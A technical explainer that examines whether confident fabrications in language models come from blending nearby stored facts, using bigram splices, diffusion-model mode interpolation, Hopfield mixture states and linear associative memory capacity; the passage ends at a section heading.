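# How interpolation between nearby training examples produces confident fabrications

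## The interpolation explanation and what it predicts

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI gives nearly the same definition in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) and describes the problem as a challenge for all large language models. Researchers have proposed several causes, including interpolation, in which a model that has learned a fact weakly, or not at all, blends the nearest facts it has stored, and the result reads like a recalled fact.

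Two questions about the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai show the appeal and limits of this idea. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web.

| Answer from | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
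| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The actual dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

All three titles are wrong, though each would suit someone in Kalai's field. GPT-4o gave the right university but was off by one on the year. These answers look like splices, false statements assembled from parts of different true ones.

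The other question was Kalai's birthday, to be given in day-month format and only if the model knew it. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The real date is in autumn. The three answers have nothing in common with each other or with anything about Kalai, so they look like prior guesses, which are wrong answers of the right type based on what is common for such questions rather than on any particular neighbouring example.

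The comparison is rougher than it seems, because the titles came from three models that answered once each and the dates from one model that answered three times. (OpenAI's announcement attributes all three titles to a single chatbot, which does not match the paper's table.) Resemblances are also easy to find once the answers are known. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the initials. One could call either answer a splice of real terms or a guess in the right style. To decide between them, one needs to know how a model produces an answer and what it means for two facts to be near each other.

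### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

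p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A model answers questions by the same process. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

A language model cannot return an empty result as a database can, because its probabilities always sum to one and some word always comes next. "I don't know" is only one of the possible outputs among which the model divides that probability. If a model has learned from training what dates look like but not when a certain person was born, it spreads probability over many dates. The program then draws one, and that date looks exactly as it would if the model had been certain.

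The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter. Parametric memory means the facts held in these parameters, as opposed to text supplied with the question. Facts share parameters, so training on one fact changes numbers that other facts also use. Closed-book answering relies on parametric memory alone. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), parametric memory goes out of date because it stays fixed once training ends, and it is especially unreliable for long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training text.

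### Embeddings and nearness

An embedding is a function that turns objects such as words, documents or images into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Boyd and Syed (2025), in *Embeddings*, give typical lengths of two or three numbers for plotting and a thousand or more for AI tasks. An embedding is meant to place two vectors close together if and only if the objects are similar. Boyd and Syed add that anyone can compute closeness, while similarity is a human judgement. For example, a reader can see that the dissertation titles resemble Kalai's field, but has to measure whether the model stored their sources close to Kalai.

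Training on text gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "difficult" and "hard", which both appear near mentions of steep hills and decisions. Likewise, two theorists who publish at the same conferences on the same problems should end up with similar vectors. This similarity helps a model infer what they have in common, but it risks errors about details they don't share, such as dissertation titles and birthdays.

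The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. One multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the inner product. As Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, notes, the inner product is biased by the lengths of the vectors, so one divides by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose three invented researchers have the embeddings A = (4, 3, 0), B = (3, 4, 0) and C = (0, 3, 4), each of length 5. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The inner product of A and B is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For A and C it is 9/25 = 0.36, so B is A's closer neighbour. Doubling B's length, to (6, 8, 0), would double its inner product with A to 48 but leave the cosine at 0.96. If a model lacks a fact about A, the interpolation explanation predicts that it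 will borrow more from B than from C.

### Errors about the world and errors about a text

The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) distinguishes "extrinsic" hallucinations, which are invented claims about the world, from "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source text. Its examples are similar to a model giving the wrong birthday and a model contradicting an article it is summarising. Contradicting the article is an error even if what the model writes happens to be true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a parallel distinction between factuality, which is correctness, and faithfulness, which is adherence to the input.

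Interpolation is a theory of closed-book errors about the world. It explains little about errors like the letter count that Kalai and colleagues report, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer, 1, is in the question itself, so the model isn't missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the model processing text as tokens rather than individual letters. Errors about a supplied text become important once a system looks up documents before it answers.

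### Three meanings of interpolation

The word "interpolation" has at least three meanings in machine learning, so readers can mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

In one sense, a model interpolates when it fits every training point exactly. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, point out that many models with zero or near-zero training error do well on new cases, even when the training labels contain a lot of noise. They mention deep networks, kernel machines, boosting and random forests. Fitting the training points exactly does not determine what a model does between them, where a missing fact would lie.

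One geometric definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of a set of points, which contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. For three points on a page, the hull is the triangle between them. Under this definition, a model interpolates if a new input falls inside the hull of the training inputs and extrapolates if it falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions new points almost never fall inside the hull. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. At d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

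This is because high-dimensional objects have nearly all their volume close to the surface, as the appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so a new point nearly always lies farther out than the others in some direction. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet photographs, which they embedded with a pretrained network, keeping a random selection of the 512 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

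Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that this is the wrong space to use. A new point can lie between two training points along a curve but miss the straight segment between them, so in the surrounding plane it counts as outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units and compressed that layer with a second network. Eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space.

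Balestriero and colleagues had already warned against reading too much into compressed spaces. They showed that standard methods for drawing data in two dimensions lose the fact that no corner of a hypercube lies in the hull of the others. The dispute over which space counts remains open, but the two sides are closer on the practical question, as neither has found that hull membership predicts accuracy well. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training examples predicts accuracy better, and more so in better networks, but the networks were small image classifiers, which are very different from a language model that stores facts.

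The interpolation explanation uses a third meaning of interpolation, blending, in which a model combines stored examples close to the query instead of recalling one of them. The convex-hull argument is not evidence against this explanation, because a question can lie outside the hull of all stored questions and still have nearest neighbours, and a weighted average of their answers lies inside the hull of those answers by definition. With text, the model must average the vectors or the probabilities before the program picks a word. If the neighbours' answers are the birth dates 4 May and 9 October, a mixture of their probabilities favours those two dates over a day in July. The output can be a splice of words from different neighbours or one neighbour's answer in full.

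### Four predictions

Stated this loosely, the explanation could fit almost any wrong answer. It becomes testable as four predictions.

1. Wrong answers come from neighbours. The false answer, or its parts, should match facts stored close to the one in question more often than facts stored far away. The comparison with distant facts is essential. If a person has 300 neighbours whose birthdays fall evenly over the year, a date picked at random has a 56% chance of matching at least one of them. A match on a rare phrase in a title is much better evidence.

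2. Errors rise where training support is thin and neighbours are many. Most accounts expect thin support to hurt, and a theorem even sets a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once. What interpolation adds is crowding: of two equally rare facts, the one with more close neighbours should go wrong more often. Publication titles are a suggestive case. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in reference lists, and yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Its authors suspect that neural networks represent titles poorly. Crowding would be one way for that to happen, but they did not test it.

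3. Confidence does not fall with support. A blend comes out of the same machinery as a memory, so it should sound just as sure. Here one has to keep the wording apart from the probability behind it. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates suggest that its probability was spread over much of the calendar, yet it gave each date without a hedge. The birthday case thus fits the prediction for wording and tells against it for probability.

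4. Supplying the missing fact removes the error. If a gap in memory causes the blend, a prompt that contains the true title should end it. This could fail. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models judged a statement by whether it had appeared in their training text, when they should have relied on the premise in front of them.

### Rival explanations

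Four other explanations account for many of the same errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are forced guesses, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn and most tests reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) attributes them to limited memory, which forces a model to compress its training data and so to accept many non-facts as facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues attribute them to failed recall. They found that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. The fourth explanation is failed abstention, meaning that the model answers when it should decline. OpenAI stresses that a model can decline when it is uncertain.

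These explanations are compatible with interpolation. Compression may push facts so close together that they blend, and neighbouring facts may fill the gap when recall fails. Because of this overlap, some of the four predictions are better tests of interpolation than others. A forced guess would also be worded confidently, and putting the right answer in the prompt should help whether the fact was missing, compressed away or stored but not recalled. It is more useful to test where the wrong answers come from and whether crowding has an effect when frequency is equal, because a model that only guesses from what is common should not favour the neighbours of the particular fact in question.

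## Blending in models simple enough to inspect

Nobody can list everything a large language model has stored, so it is hard to show that a particular error came from blending. In much smaller systems, researchers know every stored example and can check whether an output combines several of them. The simplest such system is a model that learns only which word follows which.

### Two true records and two false ones

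A bigram model chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Suppose one trains it on two invented film records, each giving an actor, a film, its director and a year: "Ana, Harbor, Reyes, 1999" and "Ben, Orchard, Reyes, 2004". Training consists of counting. Half the records begin with Ana and half with Ben. "Harbor" always follows "Ana", "Orchard" always follows "Ben", and "Reyes" follows both films. After "Reyes", the model has seen 1999 once and 2004 once, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. The probability of a whole record is the product of the steps:

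p(Ana, Harbor, Reyes, 1999) = 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4

| Output | Probability | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Harbor, Reyes, 1999 | 1/4 | yes |
| Ana, Harbor, Reyes, 2004 | 1/4 | no |
| Ben, Orchard, Reyes, 2004 | 1/4 | yes |
| Ben, Orchard, Reyes, 1999 | 1/4 | no |

Half of what the model writes is false. Both false records are splices in which every adjacent pair of words is true. Reyes did direct *Harbor*, and a Reyes film did come out in 2004. But after writing "Reyes", the model no longer has access to the film's title, which it needs to pick the right year. The false records are also exactly as likely as the true ones, so their probabilities can't be used to tell them apart.

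The example also shows the effect of crowding. If k records share the director and nothing else, the model can attach any of k years to any of k films. It produces k² records with equal probability, and only k of them are true. The false share is therefore 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two films and 90% for ten, even though each record appears once in training. A model that used the previous two words would get the year right after "Harbor, Reyes", but it would fail in the same way on records that share two words in a row. Miao and Kearns fitted bigram models to real film records from IMDb.

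A modern language model reads all of the preceding text, so it doesn't lose the title this completely. The best-studied case of blending in a neural network is image generation.

### Why a diffusion model produces samples in the gaps

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. To train one, researchers add known amounts of noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. The prediction amounts, up to a scaling factor, to an estimate of the score function:

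s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability density of the noisy data at x. The score points in the direction where the density rises fastest, so following it moves a sample towards something that resembles the training data.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through a case with only two training points, −1 and +1. If the added noise has variance t, the score is

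s(x) = (m(x) − x) / t

where m(x) is the average clean value that could have produced the noisy value x. When t is small, m(x) is almost exactly −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. At t = 0.01, the score therefore jumps from about −100 to about +100 within a few hundredths of zero. A sample that follows this exact score ends at −1 or +1, so the model can only reproduce its training data.

A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope in place of the jump. Common training methods favour functions that bend little, and the training data barely counteract this. At low noise, almost all the noisy examples lie close to −1 or +1, so an error near zero adds little to the training loss. Chen shows that a straight ramp across the middle bends almost as little as possible for a given small loss.

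The ramp changes where samples end up. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the distance around each training point within which the score stays exact. A noisy sample that starts at x on the ramp, between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, finishes at x/(1 − δ). Any other sample finishes at the nearer training point. With δ = 0.5, a sample at 0.6 still finishes at 1. A sample at 0.2, which the exact score would also have taken to 1, finishes at 0.4, where there is no training data.

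### From Gaussian clusters to hands

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained models behave this way. They count a sample as a hallucination if it has almost no probability under the true distribution. A "mode" is a cluster of data, and mode interpolation occurs when a hallucinated sample lies between two valid ones.

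Their simplest data came from three Gaussian clusters on a line, centred at 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the point halfway between neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from each. After training a model on 50,000 points, they drew 100 million samples from it, and some landed in the gaps, where no training point lay. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, samples in the wider gap became much rarer than samples between 1 and 2. In runs with 25,000 to 500,000 training points, more data meant fewer samples in the gaps. They also replaced the network with the true score function, and the interpolated samples disappeared.

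In two dimensions, the researchers used 25 clusters in a square grid and 100,000 training points. Generated samples appeared between nearest-neighbour clusters but not between diagonal ones, which are about 1.4 times as far apart. Rotating the grid into a diamond did not change this. Because they knew the position of every cluster in advance, this is good evidence for the prediction that false outputs come from interpolating between neighbours.

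The next experiment used 5,000 small black-and-white images divided into three columns. A triangle could appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with probability 0.5. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. A plain average of two images would show faint grey shapes, but the generated ones were crisp. Aithal and colleagues argue that the blending happened in the network's internal representation. In their plot of its middle layer, images with two squares lay between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. This plot is weaker evidence than the Gaussian results because it was made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page, and Balestriero and colleagues' warning about such drawings applies to it.

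In the last experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It produced sharp, realistic hands, some with missing fingers and some with six to eight. They compared the extra fingers to the extra squares, but did not identify which real hands a six-fingered one would lie between.

They also found a way to detect many of the errors. At every step, the noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished image. This estimate settles for valid samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones, so they measured its variance over a range of steps and discarded samples whose variance exceeded a threshold.

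| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

Even at these rates, about half of the images the filter removes are valid, because hallucinations are rare. Of 1,000 shape images, about 50 are hallucinated and 950 are valid, and the filter removes about 48 from each group. The right range of steps also differs between datasets. It is the last 15 of 1,000 for the clusters on a line, and steps 850 to 700, counting down to the finished image, for the shapes.

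### Later tests of the smoothing account

If smoothing causes hallucinations, sharpening the score should reduce them. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*. When they made the learned score smoother on three Gaussian clusters, by penalising large weights or training on less data, more samples fell in the gaps between them. They then added a training term that rewards steeper changes in the score. Hallucinated hands fell from 11.0% to 5.0% and invalid playing cards from 22.4% to 2.3%. Illegal chess positions fell only from 71% to 56%, and gap samples on the 25-cluster grid from 1.18% to 1.08%.

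They also prove that a learned model must leave some probability at a distance d from the data, at least C·exp(−Sd − Ld²/2). Here C is the density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the score and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A larger L lowers this minimum but doesn't guarantee that the model leaves less probability there, so the support for sharpening comes from the experiments. In those experiments, too much sharpening made hallucinations more common again.

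In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that smoothing is not the whole cause. DDPM and DDIM are two ways of running the same trained network. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step, while DDIM adds none. On the grid of 25 clusters, DDIM put more samples in the gaps between clusters than DDPM did, however many steps it used.

The mathematics shows that DDIM can leave a sample between clusters even when the score is exact. Late in the process, a DDIM sample moves quickly to the line joining the two nearest clusters and then along it. The midpoint of that line is an unstable balance point. The push away from it is zero there and weak nearby, so a sample that arrives too close can run out of time before it reaches either cluster. DDPM adds fresh noise, which moves the sample away from the midpoint. In the experiments, DDIM samples got stuck if they were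 within 15% of the line's length from the midpoint with nine steps left. Adding a few DDPM steps at that stage reduced the number of hallucinations.

This result describes what happens to a sample near the midpoint but gives little information about how many samples get there. Ashiq and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the two methods have the same distribution at every noise level. If so, an exact DDIM run would almost never end in a gap. Some error in the score must therefore probably still bring a noticeable number of samples into the gap, and the lack of noise then keeps them from leaving. This would fit Aithal and colleagues' finding that gap samples disappeared when they used the true score with DDPM.

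Blending can also be useful. Chen trained networks on points spaced evenly around a circle, and the samples fell on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points. These lines formed a polygon that came closer to the circle as the number of training points grew. A sample between two points on the circle is almost right because the truth varies smoothly there, but the same smoothing produces wrong samples between separate clusters. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every mode interpolation is a hallucination, and cites work that deliberately guides models to combine attributes in ways absent from the training data.

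### Correct parts in a false whole

Other image errors look more like the spliced film records than like midpoints. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues trained models on images of four handwritten digits in which the top two and the bottom two had the same sum, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. They held back 200 of the 670 combinations that obey this rule from training.

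The models soon drew clear digits, but most of the sums were wrong. By the end of training, a model with the common U-Net design obeyed the rule in 20.6% of its images, and a transformer-based model did so in about 90%. Four random digits would obey it 6.7% of the time. Nearly all of the successes repeated combinations from the training set, and for both models fewer than 0.5% of images showed a valid combination that was not in it. Lu and colleagues measured how much the network's output for one digit depended on that digit's own part of the image. For the U-Net, this share stayed above 75% throughout training, so the model drew each digit largely independently of the others.

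Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain wrong numbers of limbs in a similar way. In the networks they studied, each pixel depends on a patch around it, and the patch shrinks to less than about five pixels across late in image generation. One part of an image can then turn into a trouser leg without information about how many legs are already there. From this they derived a formula that assembles images from training patches without a neural network. Given the same starting noise, the formula predicted the output of trained networks on pictures of clothes with a median r² of 0.90 to 0.93, including some of the three-legged trousers.

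This explanation of extra fingers competes with mode interpolation, though Kamb and Ganguli tested it on clothes, not hands. In mode interpolation the network averages whole training examples, while in this explanation it joins pieces of them. Joining pieces is the closer parallel for facts made of separate words.

### Memories that merge

An associative memory stores a set of patterns and returns one of them when given a partial or damaged copy. Many such memories use an energy function, which assigns a number to every possible state. The stored patterns should lie at local minima of this function, and the memory recalls one by moving from the input to states of lower energy until the energy stops falling. Sometimes several stored patterns together create a local minimum that matches none of them.

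In the classical model, which John Hopfield described in 1982, a pattern is a list of +1s and −1s. One version of its energy is

E(x) = −[(ξ₁ · x)² + (ξ₂ · x)² + …]

where ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are the stored patterns. Suppose the memory stores three patterns of length eight:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern 2 | + | + | + | + | − | − | + | + |
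| Pattern 3 | + | + | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| Majority | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Each stored pattern has an inner product of 8 with itself and 0 with the other two, so its energy is −64. The bottom row takes the majority value in each position. It has an inner product of 4 with every pattern, so its energy is −(16 + 16 + 16) = −48. Flipping either of its first two entries raises the energy to −12, and flipping any other entry raises it to −44. The majority row is therefore a local minimum, and recall that reaches it will stop there, even though it differs from every stored pattern in two of the eight positions.

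Physicists call this a mixture state, a type of spurious memory. It can occur even when the memory isn't too full, because the calculation still works with every column repeated a thousand times, so that three patterns share 8,000 positions. Each entry matches at least two of the three patterns, much as every adjacent pair in the false film records is true.

Newer designs can hold far more patterns. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, studied one in which each pattern affects only states within a fixed radius r:

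E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ max(0, 1 − |x − ξ|²/r²), with r² = 2/β

The sum runs over the stored patterns ξ, and β sets the radius of each pattern's region. In practice, a tiny constant inside the logarithm keeps the energy finite. Where several regions overlap, a new minimum can form at the exact average of their patterns.

For example, suppose the memory stores the numbers 0 and 1. If r is below 0.5, the regions don't overlap and the only minima are 0 and 1. If r is between 0.5 and 1, there is a third minimum at 0.5. If r is above 1, only the minimum at 0.5 remains. At r = 0.8, an input of 0.1 leads to the true memory 0, but any input between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to 0.5. The sum inside the logarithm is 1 at each stored number and about 1.22 at 0.5, so the false memory has the lowest energy. Anyone who took low energy as a sign of reliability would trust it most. At r = 0.6, the false memory has the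 highest energy instead.

Hoover and colleagues prove that a memory using the more usual Gaussian-shaped influence can't both keep all of its patterns exactly and have extra minima. A memory using their influence function can, and at some settings the extra minima outnumbered the stored patterns by orders of magnitude. They also stored 40 photographs in compressed form. The memory could still recall all 40, and its extra minima, once decoded, looked like plausible though often blurry pictures.

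Hoover and colleagues themselves compare this system to language models. They describe a hallucination as the result of two or more stored facts interfering, so that the system settles on something that resembles a fact but was never stored. They did not test this analogy on a language model. They also tuned the radius so that patterns would overlap, and a trained language model may not have a similar setting.

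Diffusion models show a comparable stage. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes a toy model that memorised its data when it had two training points and showed the first signs of spurious minima at nine. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports the same progression on realistic data, from memorising through spurious states to producing good new samples, and treats the spurious states as an early sign of generalisation. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) adds that this does not prove that spurious states cause generalisation. More data can therefore introduce blending, as it did when the toy model went from two points to nine, or reduce it, as it did in Aithal and colleagues' experiments with tens of thousands of points.

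### From numbers and pixels to words

A diffusion model trained on the numbers 1999 and 2004 could produce 2001.5, but the bigram model can only write one of the two years. There is no word halfway between "Harbor" and "Orchard" either. So blending in text produces a wrong choice, such as the year of another film, or a wrong combination of words from different facts. The majority row and the wrong sums are closer to a fabricated fact than a sample at 0.4 is.

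If a transformer stores facts as a linear associative memory, however, it can average their vectors, and the result might lie closest to a third word that belongs to neither fact. The prediction that wrong answers match neighbours is therefore harder to test, because an error caused by blending would match neither fact.

A six-fingered hand is wrong whatever the user asked for, but "15 June" is a valid date that is wrong only for a particular person. Aithal and colleagues could define hallucinations as outputs with no similar training data, but many false answers consist of words that are common in training, so identifying them requires checking whether the answer fits the question.

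The detector doesn't transfer directly to language models either. It measures variance across the hundreds of revisions a diffusion model makes to the same image, but an ordinary language model writes each word only once. The nearest equivalent is to ask the same question several times, as with Kalai's birthday. The bigram model, given "Ana, Harbor, Reyes" repeatedly, would answer 1999 about half the time and 2004 the other half.

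## How stored facts interfere inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings on how these models answer a question about a person. An early attention layer combines the parts of the person's name into one vector. The feed-forward layers use this vector to look up facts about the person, and a late attention layer selects the fact that answers the question.

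Facts could blend during the lookup if the vector for one name resembles the vectors for other names. The simplest model of such a lookup is a single matrix.

### Storing facts in one matrix

A linear associative memory stores pairs, such as a person and a home town. Each person x has an input vector e(x) and each town y has an output vector u(y). All of these vectors consist of d numbers and have length 1. If f(x) is the home town of x, the memory is the matrix

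W = Σ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

where the sum runs over every stored person. Each term is a d × d table, with the number in row i and column j equal to the ith entry of u(f(x)) times the jth entry of e(x). Multiplying this table by a query vector q gives the town's vector u(f(x)), scaled by the similarity e(x) · q. The score of a possible answer y is therefore

score(y) = u(y) · Wq = Σ (u(y) · u(f(x))) (e(x) · q)

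Every stored fact adds something to the score of every answer. The amount is the similarity between the two towns times the similarity between the two people.

Suppose q is the vector of a stored person z, and y is that person's real home town. The term for z, called the signal, is then 1 × 1 = 1. The terms for everyone else are cross terms, and their sum is the interference. This sum is zero if all the vectors are perpendicular to each other.

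Now suppose the memory holds two invented facts, that Ana comes from Lima and Ben comes from Oslo, and someone asks about Cal, who is not in it. Cal's vector has a similarity of 0.8 to Ana's and 0.3 to Ben's, and the vectors for Lima and Oslo are perpendicular. There is no signal, so the answer consists entirely of interference, with a score of 0.8 for Lima and 0.3 for Oslo. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which multiplies each score by a scale, raises e to the result and divides by the total. With a scale of 10 and no other candidates,

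p(Lima) = e⁸ / (e⁸ + e³) ≈ 2,981 / 3,001 ≈ 99%

If 1,000 more towns have a score of zero, each adds e⁰ = 1 to the total, and the probability of Lima for Cal falls to 2,981 / 4,001, or about 75%. A question about Ana would give Lima about 96%. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the scale. At a scale of 5, with the same 1,000 towns, Lima would get about 5% for Cal.

In this example, Cal gets one neighbour's answer, but the memory can also return an answer that belongs to neither. Suppose Cal has a similarity of 0.55 to both Ana and Ben, and the vector for Madrid lies between those for Lima and Oslo, with a similarity of 0.7 to each. Lima and Oslo both score 0.55, but Madrid scores 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.77, so the memory returns Madrid.

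Interference also affects facts the memory does hold. If Ana and Ben have a similarity of s, a question about Ana gives Lima a score of 1 and Oslo a score of s. With a scale of 10 and no other candidates, the probability of Lima is 88% at s = 0.8 and 62% at s = 0.95. If both people came from Lima, Lima's score would be 1 + s, so the overlap would help. The plain sum also counts a fact again each time it appears in training, so a common fact could outweigh a rarer related one. This is one possible cause of the effect known as knowledge overshadowing.

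### How many facts fit

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular vectors, so storing more than d facts requires vectors that overlap. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a memory with one-hot embeddings (vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere) can hold at most d associations.

Random d-dimensional vectors typically have a similarity of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Nearly every cross term is a product of two such similarities, so its size is about 1/d. The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so n of them add up to about √n/d instead of n/d.

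Nichani and colleagues prove that, with random embeddings, the matrix W recalls all of its n associations if d² is larger than n times a power of log n. Since W has d² parameters, the number of facts it can store grows in proportion to its parameter count, up to logarithmic factors. They prove similar results for a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and for a one-layer transformer. No design can do much better, because recording n arbitrary answers chosen from M possibilities takes n log M bits. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* also argues from limited memory. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes and found that the number of facts the models could store grew linearly with the parameter count, and that attention parameters could partly replace feed-forward parameters.

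For large d, some matrix can recall all n facts if n ln n is below d²/2, and no matrix can if it is above. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) calculated this limit for a simplified version of the problem, in which each input has its own set of competing answers. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved it for the original version.

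A short calculation explains the formula. The correct answer has a score of about 1, and the wrong answers have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. Recall fails when this largest wrong score reaches 1:

√(2 log n) × √n / d = 1, or n log n = d²/2

For d = 1,000, this gives about 46,500 facts in a matrix of one million parameters, or roughly 21 parameters per fact.

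| Memory with d = 1,000 | Limit | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot embeddings | n = d | 1,000 |
| Random embeddings, plain sum W | n log n = d²/8 | about 13,200 |
| Random embeddings, best matrix | n log n = d²/2 | about 46,500 |

The formula is exact only as d grows without bound. In Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments, trained memories stored more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n), which fits their simulations well and would raise the predicted capacity of the best matrix to about 67,000.

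The plain sum does worse because its correct scores vary widely, and some fall below the highest wrong score. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the best matrix lifts the correct scores just above the highest wrong one. If someone queries a nearly full memory about a person it never stored, whose vector is also random, all the scores come from the same bell curve as the scores for wrong answers. The highest of them should be about as large as the correct score for a stored person, so one could not tell from the top score whether the memory holds the fact.

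An overfull memory degrades gradually. For a plain sum storing 100,000 facts with d = 1,000, Barnfield and colleagues' approximation implies that the right answer outranks about 98.7% of the others on average, but more than 1,200 wrong answers still rank above it.

However, in a full memory with random embeddings, the combined interference from thousands of unrelated facts determines which wrong answer scores highest, so errors are not blends of neighbours. With 46,500 facts and d = 1,000, no other fact typically adds more than about 0.03 to a wrong answer's score, while the typical size of all the interference together is 0.22. Errors can come from neighbours only if some entities are much closer to each other than chance would put them, as Cal was to Ana.

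Feed-forward layers can also weaken the influence of distant facts, because they are not linear. In Nichani and colleagues' feed-forward construction, each stored fact is weighted by the similarity between its input and the query, raised to a power k. With k = 3, Cal's similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.51 and 0.03, so the answer is closer to a copy of Ana's home town than to a mixture. But this would need a hidden layer about d³ units wide, while the standard width is 4d, so we can't infer from the construction how strong the effect is in real layers.

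### Learning the relation before the subject

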